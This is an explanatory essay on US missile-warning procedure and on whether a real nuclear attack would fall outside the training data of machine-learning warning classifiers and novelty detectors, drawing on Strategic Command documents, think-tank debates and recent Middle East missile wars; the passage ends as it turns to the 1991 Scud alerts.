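# Why a real nuclear attack may be out-of-distribution for any warning classifier

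## How missile warning works and what a novelty detector does

A missile-warning system monitors the world for missile launches and assesses whether any threaten the country that runs it. The United States built the first radars of its system in the 1950s and began adding its long-serving infrared warning satellites in 1970. The system's reports go to the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

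Computers have long done part of the sorting, and one contractor says machine learning now does some of it. A machine-learning model learns from examples, which for missile warning would naturally be the launches that the sensors have recorded, such as missile tests, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars. That record includes no nuclear missile attack because none has ever happened. (The two nuclear weapons used in war, in 1945, were dropped from aircraft.) Engineers can pair a model with a novelty detector, a second program that flags inputs that look unlike the examples the model learned from. But a detector that works well may flag a real nuclear attack, the event that the warning system exists to recognize. How serious this problem is depends on how warning reaches a decision-maker and on what a novelty detector computes.

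### From a launch to a warning

Much of what the public can learn about US procedure comes from SI 534-16, a September 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director reviewed it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026). Hayes cautions that a later order may have replaced the instruction, but considers its basic design as relevant now as in 2011.

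Strategic Command divided warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means analyzing the event's characteristics, such as its location and direction, to determine whether it threatens US interests. Notification means sending the results to command centers by computer link or by voice.

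Detection of an intercontinental ballistic missile fired at North America starts with infrared satellites, which can pick up the heat of its burning motor. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a Space Force directive, gives the job of finding missiles in powered flight to the 2nd Space Warning Squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. The squadron works with the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose sensors are in geosynchronous and highly elliptical orbits. The directive also lists the older Defense Support Program satellites, but the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026, according to Albon's *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026).

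Missile warning systems compared new events with past ones before the field used machine learning. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated a run of false alerts, explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the system of the time compared each infrared signature with signatures previously observed from Soviet missiles. Other phenomena, in the atmosphere and on the ground, could produce similar signatures. The system therefore had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming crews with irrelevant reports, and the senators called that balance a continuing problem.

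Some minutes later the missile comes within range of a ground radar. The United States has early-warning radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, North Dakota and Greenland, and works with another in England. In December 2025 Combat Forces Command, also part of the Space Force, accepted a newer one, the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, for missile warning and tracking. A radar tracks a solid object and a satellite registers heat, so whatever fools one is unlikely to fool the other in the same way. Specialists call checking one against the other "dual phenomenology." Space Operations Command wrote in the 2022 directive that satellite outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning." *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, states that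 a US alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems.

During these steps, crews and computers also carry out discrimination, estimating where the missile came from and where it will land. Strategic Command's categories, as Hayes reproduces them, depend mostly on where it will land. A "missile threat" could threaten North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, allies or national security interests, while a "non-threat missile event" could not. Planned American and Canadian launches have their own category. "Attack" is not a category because Strategic Command left that judgment to commanders. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air and space defense command, assesses attacks on North America. Strategic Command's commander makes the assessment when the command responsible for a region cannot. A classifier that could output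 "attack" would therefore take over part of a judgment that the instruction reserves for commanders.

A missile warning can pass through up to three conferences, each involving more senior people. In the system Hart and Goldwater described in 1980, duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference to look at the data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference would add people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would add the president. In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 more to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and no event had ever led to a missile attack conference. The whole process has to happen while the missile is in flight, which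 takes about 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and can be much shorter for one fired from a submarine.

Strategic Command did not expect the process to be free of error. Each of the three roles involves an adjustable trade-off between doing the job and avoiding anomalous reports, and according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." One of the four threat assessment conferences involved such a report. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, built to watch for submarine-launched missiles, picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. Operators could have made the radar less likely to do this, but they would have risked missing a real missile on a similar path.

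Where to set the balance depends on the consequences of a mistake. Theater warning covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces and allies in a particular region. Because those missiles arrive quickly, commanders adopted a policy called "assured" warning, under which crews send a report as fast as they can and accept a higher likelihood of false ones. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release such a report, but in a crisis or a war the site commander may cut that to one. Soldiers who take shelter because of a false report lose a little time, whereas a false report of an attack on North America could feed into a decision to launch nuclear weapons. For that kind of attack, Strategic Command saw "little room for error" and demanded information that was timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous.

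Hayes doubts that anyone can meet that last demand. He argues that real information usually arrives degraded, and that basing decisions on the assumption that it is unambiguous is likely to mislead. The instruction gives him some support, since it defines several kinds of crew error. A "false report" describes an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release. A "mission failure" is a real missile event that an operator failed to release. "Mistyping" covers errors such as reporting a theater missile in the wrong category. Any program added to this chain, including a novelty detector, faces the same trade-off between false reports and missed events.

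### Tactical and strategic warning

Tactical warning comes from sensors and means that missiles are already in the air, so a government has minutes to respond. Strategic warning comes mostly from intelligence, such as reports of submarines leaving port in unusual numbers or warheads moving out of storage, and means that an attack may be coming. It can arrive hours, days or weeks ahead, and it can turn out to be wrong without anyone launching anything.

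Official documents do not clearly distinguish strategic from tactical warning. A Strategic Command instruction defined strategic warning as a notification that enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent, coming minutes, hours, days or longer beforehand and probably from intelligence sources. This is close to the usual sense, though rather elastic. But the same instruction uses "strategic missile warning" for the output of satellites and radars in a system officially named Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment. Herb Lin, who reviewed Hayes's analysis, pointed out that an "imminent" attack could mean two things here. One is tactical warning of a strategic missile attack, which allows minutes or tens of minutes. The other is a judgment, drawn mostly from non-technical signs, that an attack of strategic significance is about to occur, which allows at least hours or days. Hayes concludes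 that the instruction conflates the two.

The term "strategic" is confusing partly because it has two opposites. It describes the target when contrasted with "theater", so a strategic missile is one that can reach the homeland. It describes the kind of evidence when contrasted with "tactical". People outside the military, including Saltini and colleagues, also use "strategic warning" for what satellites and radars detect.

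A classifier that processes infrared and radar data works on tactical warning. It has no information about submarines leaving port or a crisis in the news unless someone supplies it. The officers who read its output usually have that information, and they may interpret the same output quite differently in a tense week than in a quiet one.

### What is public about machine learning in the system

The public record here is thin. Its most specific claim concerns FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the Space Force's new ground system for handling data from infrared warning satellites. On September 23, 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted a delivery that included new data-processing software from SciTec, a New Jersey defense contractor. In a press release three weeks later, Matt McHugh, an executive director at SciTec, said the company was delivering "AI/ML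 throughout the stack" together with new image processing and signal detection (SciTec, 2025). He said the combination made the system more sensitive, able to detect "more and stealthier threats sooner" and to track them for longer.

Government statements about the same delivery are more reserved. Space Operations Command described better speed and accuracy and more automation in working with the sensors. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, described improved sensor processing, extended tracking and faster threat detection. Neither mentions machine learning, so the claim about AI rests on the word of the company that sells the software. The claim is believable, because learned models are good at finding faint moving signals in noisy images, but it doesn't specify what the models do. A program that cleans up an image and one that labels a launch as a test or an attack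 could both count as AI "in the stack", but only the second would be a warning classifier.

FORGE first went into operation at a center at Buckley that handles battlespace awareness and technical intelligence for theater-level events, according to an official article by Sodders, *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. Officials expected it to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which has the round-the-clock national warning mission, by early 2027. Work on the system continues, and Griffith (2026) reported in *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* that SciTec had added data from geosynchronous infrared sensors. No one in these accounts claims that a learned model already decides whether North America is under attack.

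The Pentagon wants models to do more. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for software that would combine satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software should show results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably two, and should issue "confidence-scored alerts". These alerts could go to a human analyst or feed an automated process. The unit complained that existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart, track emerging threats and keep their models of threats up to date.

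Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that much of the nuclear command system is classified and that they had to infer parts of their account from open sources. They expect AI to combine data from different sensors, which should reduce false alarms and speed up confirmation. They also cite General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who described AI as central to modernizing the system and said that human judgment would remain the final authority on nuclear use.

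None of these documents mentions a novelty detector. The training sets are not public, so outsiders cannot check which launches SciTec's models learned from or whether the company added simulated attacks to the real recordings. An argument about how a warning classifier would treat an attack therefore has to start from the publicly known fact that the sensors have never had a nuclear missile attack to record.

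### What a novelty detector computes

A warning classifier is a model trained to sort sensor events into types such as background, space launch, missile test or attack. Its developers give it many correctly labeled past events and adjust it until its own labels match. The range of events in this training data, and how often each kind occurs, make up the training distribution.

An input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. An input can be missing from the training data without being out-of-distribution. If a country tests the same missile every spring and the developers leave out last year's test, that test is new to the model, but it comes from the same source as the others and the model should handle it. Developers hold back data this way to test their models. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, who work mostly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories,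 describe such held-out data as statistically but not literally identical to the training data in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). Data from actual use may come from a different distribution.

They also distinguish two ways an input can depart from the training distribution. It may belong to a class missing from the training data, or it may belong to a familiar class but come from changed conditions, as when a radar views a known vehicle from a much steeper angle. A nuclear attack could fit either description, depending on how the classes are defined. It is a new class if the classes are kinds of event, but if they are types of missile, an attack might consist entirely of familiar missiles flying in unfamiliar circumstances.

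A novelty detector gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is, and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. The simplest kind compares one measurement with its past average. Suppose that past launches burned for 120 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. (The standard deviation measures how widely the burn times scatter around the average.) A new launch burns for 180 seconds. Its score is its distance from the average, counted in standard deviations:

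(180 − 120) / 40 = 1.5

If the threshold is 3, the detector doesn't flag the burn, which was longer than usual but well within the range of past launches. A burn would have to last more than 240 seconds to be flagged as too long. Three standard deviations below the average is zero seconds, so the detector could never flag a burn as too short, a blind spot that its designers might not have intended.

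The threshold is a choice, and two rates describe what the choice costs. The false-flag rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags. The hit rate is the probability that it flags a real attack. Suppose that harmless burn times follow a bell curve with the figures above. Suppose also, purely for the arithmetic, that an attack consists of one missile from a type that burns for 180 seconds on average, with the same spread. The two rates then move together:

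| Threshold | Burn times that raise a flag | False-flag rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | over 240 seconds | about 0.1% | about 7% |
| 2 | under 40 or over 200 seconds | about 5% | about 31% |
| 1 | under 80 or over 160 seconds | about 32% | about 70% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 catches ten times as many of the imagined attacks, but it also flags nearly a third of all ordinary launches. Using a measurement on which attacks and harmless launches differed more would catch more attacks without raising more false alarms, which moving the threshold alone cannot do. Strategic Command described the same tradeoff for warning as a whole.

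Practical detectors use many measurements at once and come in several kinds with different weaknesses, but their designers commonly set the threshold in a similar way. Rainey and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target, with random noise added. A classifier represents each image internally as a long list of numbers, and they used these lists to measure how far each training image lay from its nearest neighbors. They then set the threshold at the distance that only 1 percent of the training images exceeded. When they ran the detector on 10,000 new images made in nearly the same way, it flagged between 1.0 and 1.7 percent of them, depending on the model and the settings. So a designer can choose a false-flag rate in advance and come close to it, provided that future harmless inputs resemble past ones.

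Nobody can check the hit rate this way. The 7 percent and the 70 percent in the table came from an invented burn time, and nobody has a recorded one from a real nuclear attack to replace it. An engineer can estimate the hit rate from simulations or from missiles fired in other wars, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those substitutes resemble a real nuclear attack.

A flag means that the input is unlike the training data, not that it is an attack or that the classifier has made an error. A launch that burned for 300 seconds would score 4.5 and raise a flag, and the cause might be a new space rocket, a faulty sensor, two launches that the software had joined into one, or a weapon that the satellites had never recorded before. The classifier may still have labeled the launch correctly. Rainey and colleagues found many radar images that their detector flagged and their classifiers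 still identified. The classifier's confidence is a separate measure of how strongly the model favors its label, though some novelty detectors use low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

The absence of a flag is equally poor evidence of safety. A detector that measured only burn time classified the missile that burned for 180 seconds as ordinary, and it would have done the same if the missile had carried a nuclear warhead.

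## The argument that a working detector would flag a real attack

A novelty detector exists to catch inputs that the classifier's training did not cover. A nuclear attack is an obvious candidate, since no classifier has ever learned from a real one. The argument that a working detector would flag an attack takes four steps:

1. The training data contain no real nuclear attack.
2. A real attack would differ from those data in what the detector measures.
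3. A working detector flags inputs that differ from the training data in what it measures.
4. Therefore a working detector would flag a real attack.

Hardly anyone disputes that the data contain no real attack. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued for more AI in nuclear command, readily agreed in the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *PONI Live Debate* (2025). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise says of training data for fighting nuclear wars that "there is none." A working detector also flags inputs that differ from its training data, nearly by definition, although "working" can mean more than one thing. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that an attack would look different to the detector.

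If the argument is right, a working detector would give the crew on watch a reason to distrust the classifier during a real attack. Suppose missiles are on their way to North America and the classifier labels them an attack. The detector would flag the event, so the crew would receive the warning together with a signal that the input is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. They would have only minutes to decide whether to believe the warning.

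If the detector raises no flag during a real attack, either the attack resembled the classifier's training data or the detector missed an unfamiliar attack. In the second case, the crew is relying on a label that the training data do little to support. The crew would see the same screen either way. Engineers cannot know in advance which to expect, because nobody can measure the detector's hit rate on real attacks.

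Removing the detector would not solve the problem, which comes from the lack of training data on real attacks. The classifier would still receive the same unfamiliar input, but nobody would be alerted that it was unfamiliar.

### Missing data in strategic warning

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that warning of a preemptive nuclear attack is inherently hard to automate because "there is zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate that one was imminent. They were discussing decision support systems, programs that help leaders judge threats. Analysts could write rules for such a program, but they might not know what the real indicators would be. A machine-learning system would lack the data to learn them, and could at best show that some behavior was "outside the norm."

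That last phrase is a fair description of a flag. The three authors thought such flags could be useful, since software can scan far more data for unusual activity than human analysts can. They compared the task to catching malicious software, where a program can look for the known signatures of past attacks or use machine learning to find unusual activity that has no known signature yet. They had doubts about the next step, in which someone combines the indicators into an estimate of how likely an attack is.

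All of this concerns strategic warning. The historical example is VRYAN, a Cold War computer program that Soviet leaders assigned to the KGB, their intelligence service. The program tracked the balance of forces between the superpowers and was supposed to show when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted the leaders' fears, and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears. No real attack was on record, so nobody could check the program's output against a known case.

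The argument is strongest in strategic warning because there are few substitutes for the missing examples. Intelligence services can record mobilizations and exercises, but none of them ended in a nuclear attack, so the records don't show how preparations for a real attack would differ. A warning system would also need to recognize a decision in the minds of a few leaders, who may not have made it yet. Horowitz and colleagues also pointed out that a country preparing to strike first might look much like one that expects an attack and is preparing to retaliate.

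But if preparations for a first strike resemble the precautions that countries took in past crises, a detector trained on those crises may not flag them as unusual. A government planning a "bolt from the blue," an attack that comes without a crisis beforehand, would also have strong reason to keep its preparations looking routine. The 2019 paper is good evidence that a classifier could not learn to recognize an imminent attack from real examples, but weaker evidence that a novelty detector would flag one, since "at best" allows for the possibility that it would not.

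### Scharre's broader case

Paul Scharre, one of the three authors and executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, extended the argument about missing data in the CSIS debate in January 2025. He opposed the motion that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in nuclear command systems. Scharre argued that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" and are effectively blind when a situation falls outside their training data. There is no training set for nuclear war, so a war or a serious crisis would fall outside that data.

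In Scharre's view, the problem was worse because the failure might come without warning. A system could perform well for years in peacetime, earn its operators' trust, and then fail when they needed it. Scharre compared this with self-driving cars, which have had fatal accidents even though developers can test them on the roads where they will operate. A nuclear warning system can't be tested under the conditions of a real attack, and accidents during its development would be unacceptable.

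A working novelty detector would partly answer this objection by alerting operators that the input was unlike the classifier's training data, so the failure would no longer be silent. Operators would then face the first half of the dilemma, in which the screen shows an attack and they have a reason to doubt it.

In the debate at CSIS, Scharre accepted AI for tasks that have plenty of data and a clear right answer, especially those that are the same in war as in peace. Landing an aircraft and identifying a mobile missile launcher in an image are two examples. Scharre's example of a "terrible application" was a predictive system for strategic warning, which would give "indications and warning of a surprise attack."

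A warning classifier for missiles in flight falls between these cases. Detecting a burning rocket motor is similar to identifying a launcher. Deciding whether the launch is part of a nuclear attack depends much more on context, and Scharre was wary of AI that supplies information for nuclear decisions if that information might be different in a crisis. So the debate does not settle whether the argument about missing data applies to tactical warning.

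The 2019 paper does not apply its remark about "zero actual data" to sensors that detect launches. In a separate passage on early warning, it says that more advanced automation could improve awareness and reduce the risk of false alarms. Horowitz (2026), however, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers who wanted an algorithm to detect missile launches would have to train it on simulated data, because there is no large set of nuclear attacks to draw on. Horowitz wrote that this would raise the risk of accidents or flaws.

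That conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of recorded attacks alone. Satellites have recorded many launches, and an algorithm that only has to detect a launch could learn from those. The lack of attack data matters if launches in an attack would look different from the recorded ones, or if the algorithm has to recognize the attack as an attack. The argument therefore applies to missiles in flight only if being part of a nuclear attack changes what the sensors measure.

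### Absent is not the same as out-of-distribution

Without that premise, the absence of attacks from the training data does not show that an attack would differ from those data, because an input can be absent from the training data without being out-of-distribution. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes generalizing to similar but unseen data as the normal operation of machine learning. Rainey and colleagues tested a detector that flagged fewer than 2 percent of its new radar images, none of which had been in the training set.

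A detector has a good chance of noticing events that are missing from a data set because they are physically unusual, but nuclear missile attacks are missing because no government has ordered one. An infrared satellite measures heat, and an order to attack does not change the heat of a single rocket motor. An attack might differ from other launches in how many missiles rise at once or where they are heading, but a detector can respond to those differences only if its designers gave it measurements that capture them.

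A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this step. Let *a* be the probability that a real attack would be out-of-distribution in what the detector measures. Let *t* be the probability that the detector flags such an attack, and let *f* be the probability that it flags an attack that looks familiar. Then:

hit rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose the detector is a good one, so that *t* is 95 percent. Suppose also that it flags a familiar-looking attack about as often as it flags harmless events, so that *f* is 1 percent. These figures are invented, but they show what happens when only *a* changes:

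| Probability that an attack is out-of-distribution (*a*) | Hit rate | Share of unflagged attacks that were out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 86% | about 31% |
| 50% | 48% | about 5% |
| 10% | about 10% | about 0.6% |

The same detector would flag most attacks in the first row and miss most of them in the last. Better engineering would not close the gap, because even a *t* of 100 percent would raise the hit rate in the last row only to about 11 percent. Designers might raise *a* by choosing measurements on which they expect an attack to stand out, but they have no real attack to check that expectation against.

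The right-hand column quantifies the other half of the dilemma, which is how to interpret the absence of a flag. When *a* is low, nearly all unflagged attacks looked familiar, but when *a* is 90 percent, the detector should have caught nearly a third of them. A crew that doesn't know *a* cannot tell which case it is in. The four-step argument removes this uncertainty by assuming that *a* is 100 percent, but the lack of data does not justify that assumption.

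### Whether the argument also disqualifies people

No living warning officer has seen a nuclear missile attack either. If a lack of examples makes a classifier untrustworthy, it seems to make the crew untrustworthy too, and the argument proves too much. *ChatNC3*, Breaking Defense's report on the CSIS debate, noted that the lack of nuclear wars is a problem "even for human analysts" looking for signs of an attack.

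This objection is strong against the broad claim that nothing can recognize an attack without having learned from one, but weaker against the four-step argument, which concludes only that a detector would raise a flag. An officer could also judge an attack to be unlike anything they had seen and still recognize it as an attack. People can learn what an attack would look like from written doctrine, physics and other people, whereas a narrow classifier has only the examples its developers supply.

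Scharre answered the comparison by saying that "humans can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't." The main example was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty in 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov wondered why there were only five, since a surprise attack should have involved an overwhelming number. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that new technology often fails. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) adds that early-warning radars had not picked up the missiles. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction.

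Petrov's case is weaker evidence of human adaptability than it first appears. According to Horowitz and colleagues, he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, so he made a good judgment while very unsure. He also assumed that a real American attack would involve more than five missiles, which would have misled him if the United States had chosen to fire only five.

In 1941 people faced a real attack that was new to them, and the outcome was much worse. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes two privates, George Elliott and Joseph Lockard, who were using a radar in Hawaii mainly for practice on the morning of December 7. They picked up what looked like 50 or more aircraft, 137 miles away. Lockard, who later called it the largest group they had ever seen on the screen, tested the equipment for faults and found none. He reported the sighting, and headquarters told them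 the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor began within minutes.

Lockard's report resembled a flag from a novelty detector that was working well. He told headquarters that something was unusual and that the equipment seemed to be in order, but headquarters still settled on a familiar explanation, and the defenders lost their warning. Petrov also decided that an alarming and unfamiliar reading was probably harmless, and his decision may have prevented a war. Two cases cannot establish how reliably people handle novelty, but they show that Scharre's contrast is too simple.

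Petrov had information from outside the satellite system. Lin makes a related point about a false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer. A realistic tape would contain all the sensor data expected in a real attack. In Lin's view, an AI that combined only sensor data would almost certainly have interpreted the tape as real, and correcting the error required someone who could look beyond the sensors. The advantage Lin describes comes from having other information, not from being good at handling novelty. A novelty detector trained to treat such data as familiar would not have flagged the tape.

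People may also adapt less well when their job is to supervise a machine. Depp and Scharre call it unrealistic to expect someone to watch an automated system for hours, then suddenly notice that it has failed and take over. In 2003, US Patriot air-defense crews shot down two friendly aircraft even though humans had the final say over firing. Horowitz cites an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people performed a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events the aid did not flag and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other valid indicators. An officer reading a classifier's output is in a similar position, so Scharre's own work gives some reason to doubt that the officer would respond as flexibly as Petrov did.

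### General models and sensor classifiers

The other half of Scharre's contrast, that AI cannot respond to novelty, is too sweeping a claim about AI in general. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that the most advanced AI has moved from narrow, task-specific systems to more flexible ones that can plan, reason and carry out complex work on their own. That flexibility is a reason to doubt Scharre's claim, but it doesn't show how such a system would handle the first nuclear missile attack in history.

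General models are also more like officers than like sensor classifiers because their training text can include nuclear doctrine, accounts of false alarms and descriptions of attacks that never took place. Petrov's question about the five missiles has been printed many times, so a general model could generate it. Lin wrote in 2025 that AI is no better equipped than people to deal with "unknown unknowns", and that people can sometimes intuit them, while AI depends on data and explicit frameworks. That may be true, but the data used to train a text model include a good deal of human speculation about nuclear war.

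None of this applies to a classifier trained only on infrared signatures and radar tracks. Mishra and Reiner describe the AI now entering nuclear command systems as narrow, meaning that developers build each system for a specific task. Such systems cannot transfer knowledge between domains or understand the wider context of what they do, and they often need retraining when their environment changes. They add that missile early warning relies on rule-based AI to identify launches and trajectories, and on human operators to validate the results. Scharre's claim therefore holds up much better for a warning classifier than for AI as a whole. A narrow classifier may still label a new event correctly if it resembles the training examples, but otherwise the classifier has no doctrine or news reports to draw on.

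Designers could narrow this difference by adding a general model that reads intelligence reports alongside the sensor data. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit requested software that merges the two kinds of information, although Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon for now. A combined system would have no more recorded attacks to learn from than a sensor classifier, but it could take account of a crisis in the news, or of how odd it would be for a surprise attack to consist of five missiles.

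## The reply that a missile fired in war looks like one fired in a test

The argument that a working detector would flag an attack assumes that an attack would look different to the sensors. One reply is that it would not, because a missile's design determines how bright its exhaust plume is, how long it burns, when each stage takes over from the last and which paths it can fly, whatever the intentions of the people who launched it. The warhead matters only through properties such as its weight, which a dummy can copy. If a country has tested a missile within range of the sensors, the recordings are therefore fair samples of how the same missile would look in an attack.

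Armed forces have good reason to make their tests realistic, because a country that wants to know whether its missiles would work in a war has to fire the ones it would use. In October 2020, for example, US Air Force Global Strike Command launched an unarmed Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile, in an operational test, according to a photo caption in Breaking Defense.

During the Cold War, Defense Support Program satellites measured the burn times and trajectories of new Soviet missiles. According to The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, these measurements could help assess new intercontinental missiles when combined with other data, such as intercepted radio signals.

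A little notation makes the reply more precise. Let *x* be what the sensors measure on a single launch, and let *m* be the type of missile. Then:

P(*x* in war) = the sum, over all types *m*, of P(*m* in war) × P(*x* given *m*)

P(*x* in tests) = the sum, over all types *m*, of P(*m* in tests) × P(*x* given *m*)

The reply is that P(*x* given *m*) is the same in both lines. A war can change the mix of missiles, but not how each type looks. If a detector flags 1 percent of the test launches of one type of missile, it should also flag about 1 percent of that type's launches in an attack.

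The reply is convincing for brightness, burn time and staging, but less so for the flight path, because the crew chooses where to aim a missile within the limits of its design. Russia usually aims its long-range tests at the Kamchatka peninsula, on its own territory. North Korea has fired its longest-range missiles almost straight up, so they came down in the sea nearby. Neither path leads to North America. Tests differ most from attacks in direction and location, which Strategic Command relies on to separate threatening launches from harmless ones.

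### What the sensors have already recorded

The sensors have recorded space launches and regional wars as well as missile tests. Strategic Command's definition of a "missile event," as Hayes reproduces it, covers ballistic missiles, surface-to-air missiles, antiballistic missiles, space launches and objects re-entering from space. The Defense Support Program satellites also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, as Albon notes, so developers would have plenty of examples of background heat.

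Hayes reports that crews at Buckley Space Force Base typically handle between 6 and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, compared with hundreds in a day during some wars. The figure for an uneventful shift is only a rough guide because it comes from a documentary posted on YouTube in November 2025. If Buckley ran just two such shifts a day, the sensors would record between about 4,400 and 14,600 missiles a year. Hayes adds that there is no current public data on how many events the system detects and dismisses each day.

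Iran's recent attacks include some of the largest raids. Long War Journal's *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (2026), compiled from open sources, lists at least 15 operations from January 2024 to June 2026. They range from two missiles fired at the United Arab Emirates to more than 1,400 fired across the region during the US-Iran war of 2026. US infrared satellites warned American and Israeli forces of the attacks on Israel in April and October 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*. Long War Journal estimates that Iran fired about 120 missiles in the April attack and 180 to 200 in the October attack.

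Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles in its June 2025 war with Israel, according to Israeli military figures reported in The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers after 12 days of fighting*. Ari Cicurel of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, counted 574. The sizes of the individual waves are more useful for a detector than these totals. Cicurel (2025), in *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates*, found that Iran launched 12 waves in the first three nights, with 20 to 33 missiles in each, and fired about 200 missiles on the first night.

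The 2026 war began with a larger bombardment. Cicurel (2026), in *Iran’s Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, gives daily totals of 428, 170, 186, 108 and 42 missiles for the first five days, counting all targets. Other tallies are lower. Gulf News' *Iran's barrage was supposed to wreak havoc in Mideast* lists 350, 175 and 120 for the first three days, and CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* puts the total by the fourth day at more than 500, against Cicurel's 892. The exact numbers are uncertain, but by every count the war opened with far more missiles than crews at Buckley would see on a quiet shift.

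Even on the first day, Iran fired its missiles in separate salvos. The Jerusalem Post described about ten salvos at Israel over 24 hours, each with a dozen or at most a couple of dozen missiles. An opinion article from TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, said the first salvo had roughly 30 missiles and a second wave followed 18 minutes later. From the fifth day on, Iran fired an average of 33 missiles a day, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank.

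These wars weaken the claim that a classifier could learn only from peacetime launches, but Iran fired short- and medium-range missiles. The longest-range missile in Cicurel's list of Iran's arsenal can fly 3,000 kilometers, not far enough to reach North America from Iran. A classifier could learn what a large raid looks like from recordings of these wars and what an intercontinental missile looks like from recordings of tests, but no war has produced a recording of a large raid by intercontinental missiles.

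### Mineiro's case for AI in classification

The physical-similarity reply supports much of what Sarah Mineiro proposed in the CSIS debate, though she did not use it herself. She wanted AI to process sensor data, classify events and determine flight paths, with any time saved going to the person deciding how to respond. She would allow AI almost everywhere in nuclear command except in releasing weapons automatically, and considered it most suitable for the early stages, such as planning, characterization and identification.

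Mineiro also argued that AI was already in use throughout the system, including in the certified systems for warning and attack assessment. Mineiro was using a broad legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. Rule-based software could meet that definition without learning from examples, so the claim doesn't show that a learned classifier already sorts launches.

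Mineiro listed "pattern deviation" among the things machines do best, along with characterization and identification. A novelty detector finds deviations from a pattern, so Mineiro's proposal could include one. Mineiro acknowledged that the training data might be biased and called on the Defense Department to study its data sets and make them available.

Scharre agreed that buying time was a worthy goal, but doubted AI would achieve it if leaders did not know whether to trust its output. An algorithm's prediction might arrive early and still add "more noise" to a chaotic situation. Scharre also thought a system right 80 or 90 percent of the time might be good enough in many fields, but not in nuclear command.

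Physical similarity answers part of this objection. If a missile's plume looks the same in war as in peace, engineers can measure how accurately a classifier identifies it in peacetime and expect similar accuracy in an attack. But that similarity doesn't give them reason to expect the same accuracy on tasks that depend on why someone launched the missile. The reply also assumes that war doesn't much change the rest of the sensors' surroundings, which the 1991 Gulf War gives some reason to doubt.

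### Satellites, Scuds and Patriots in 1991

In 1991 Iraq fired modified Scuds, short-range ballistic missiles of Soviet design, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States detected them with Defense Support Program satellites, which it had built to watch for Soviet missiles. The Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* calls the satellites the key component of the Scud alert process. US Space Command assessed their detections and rapidly passed alerts to American and allied forces.

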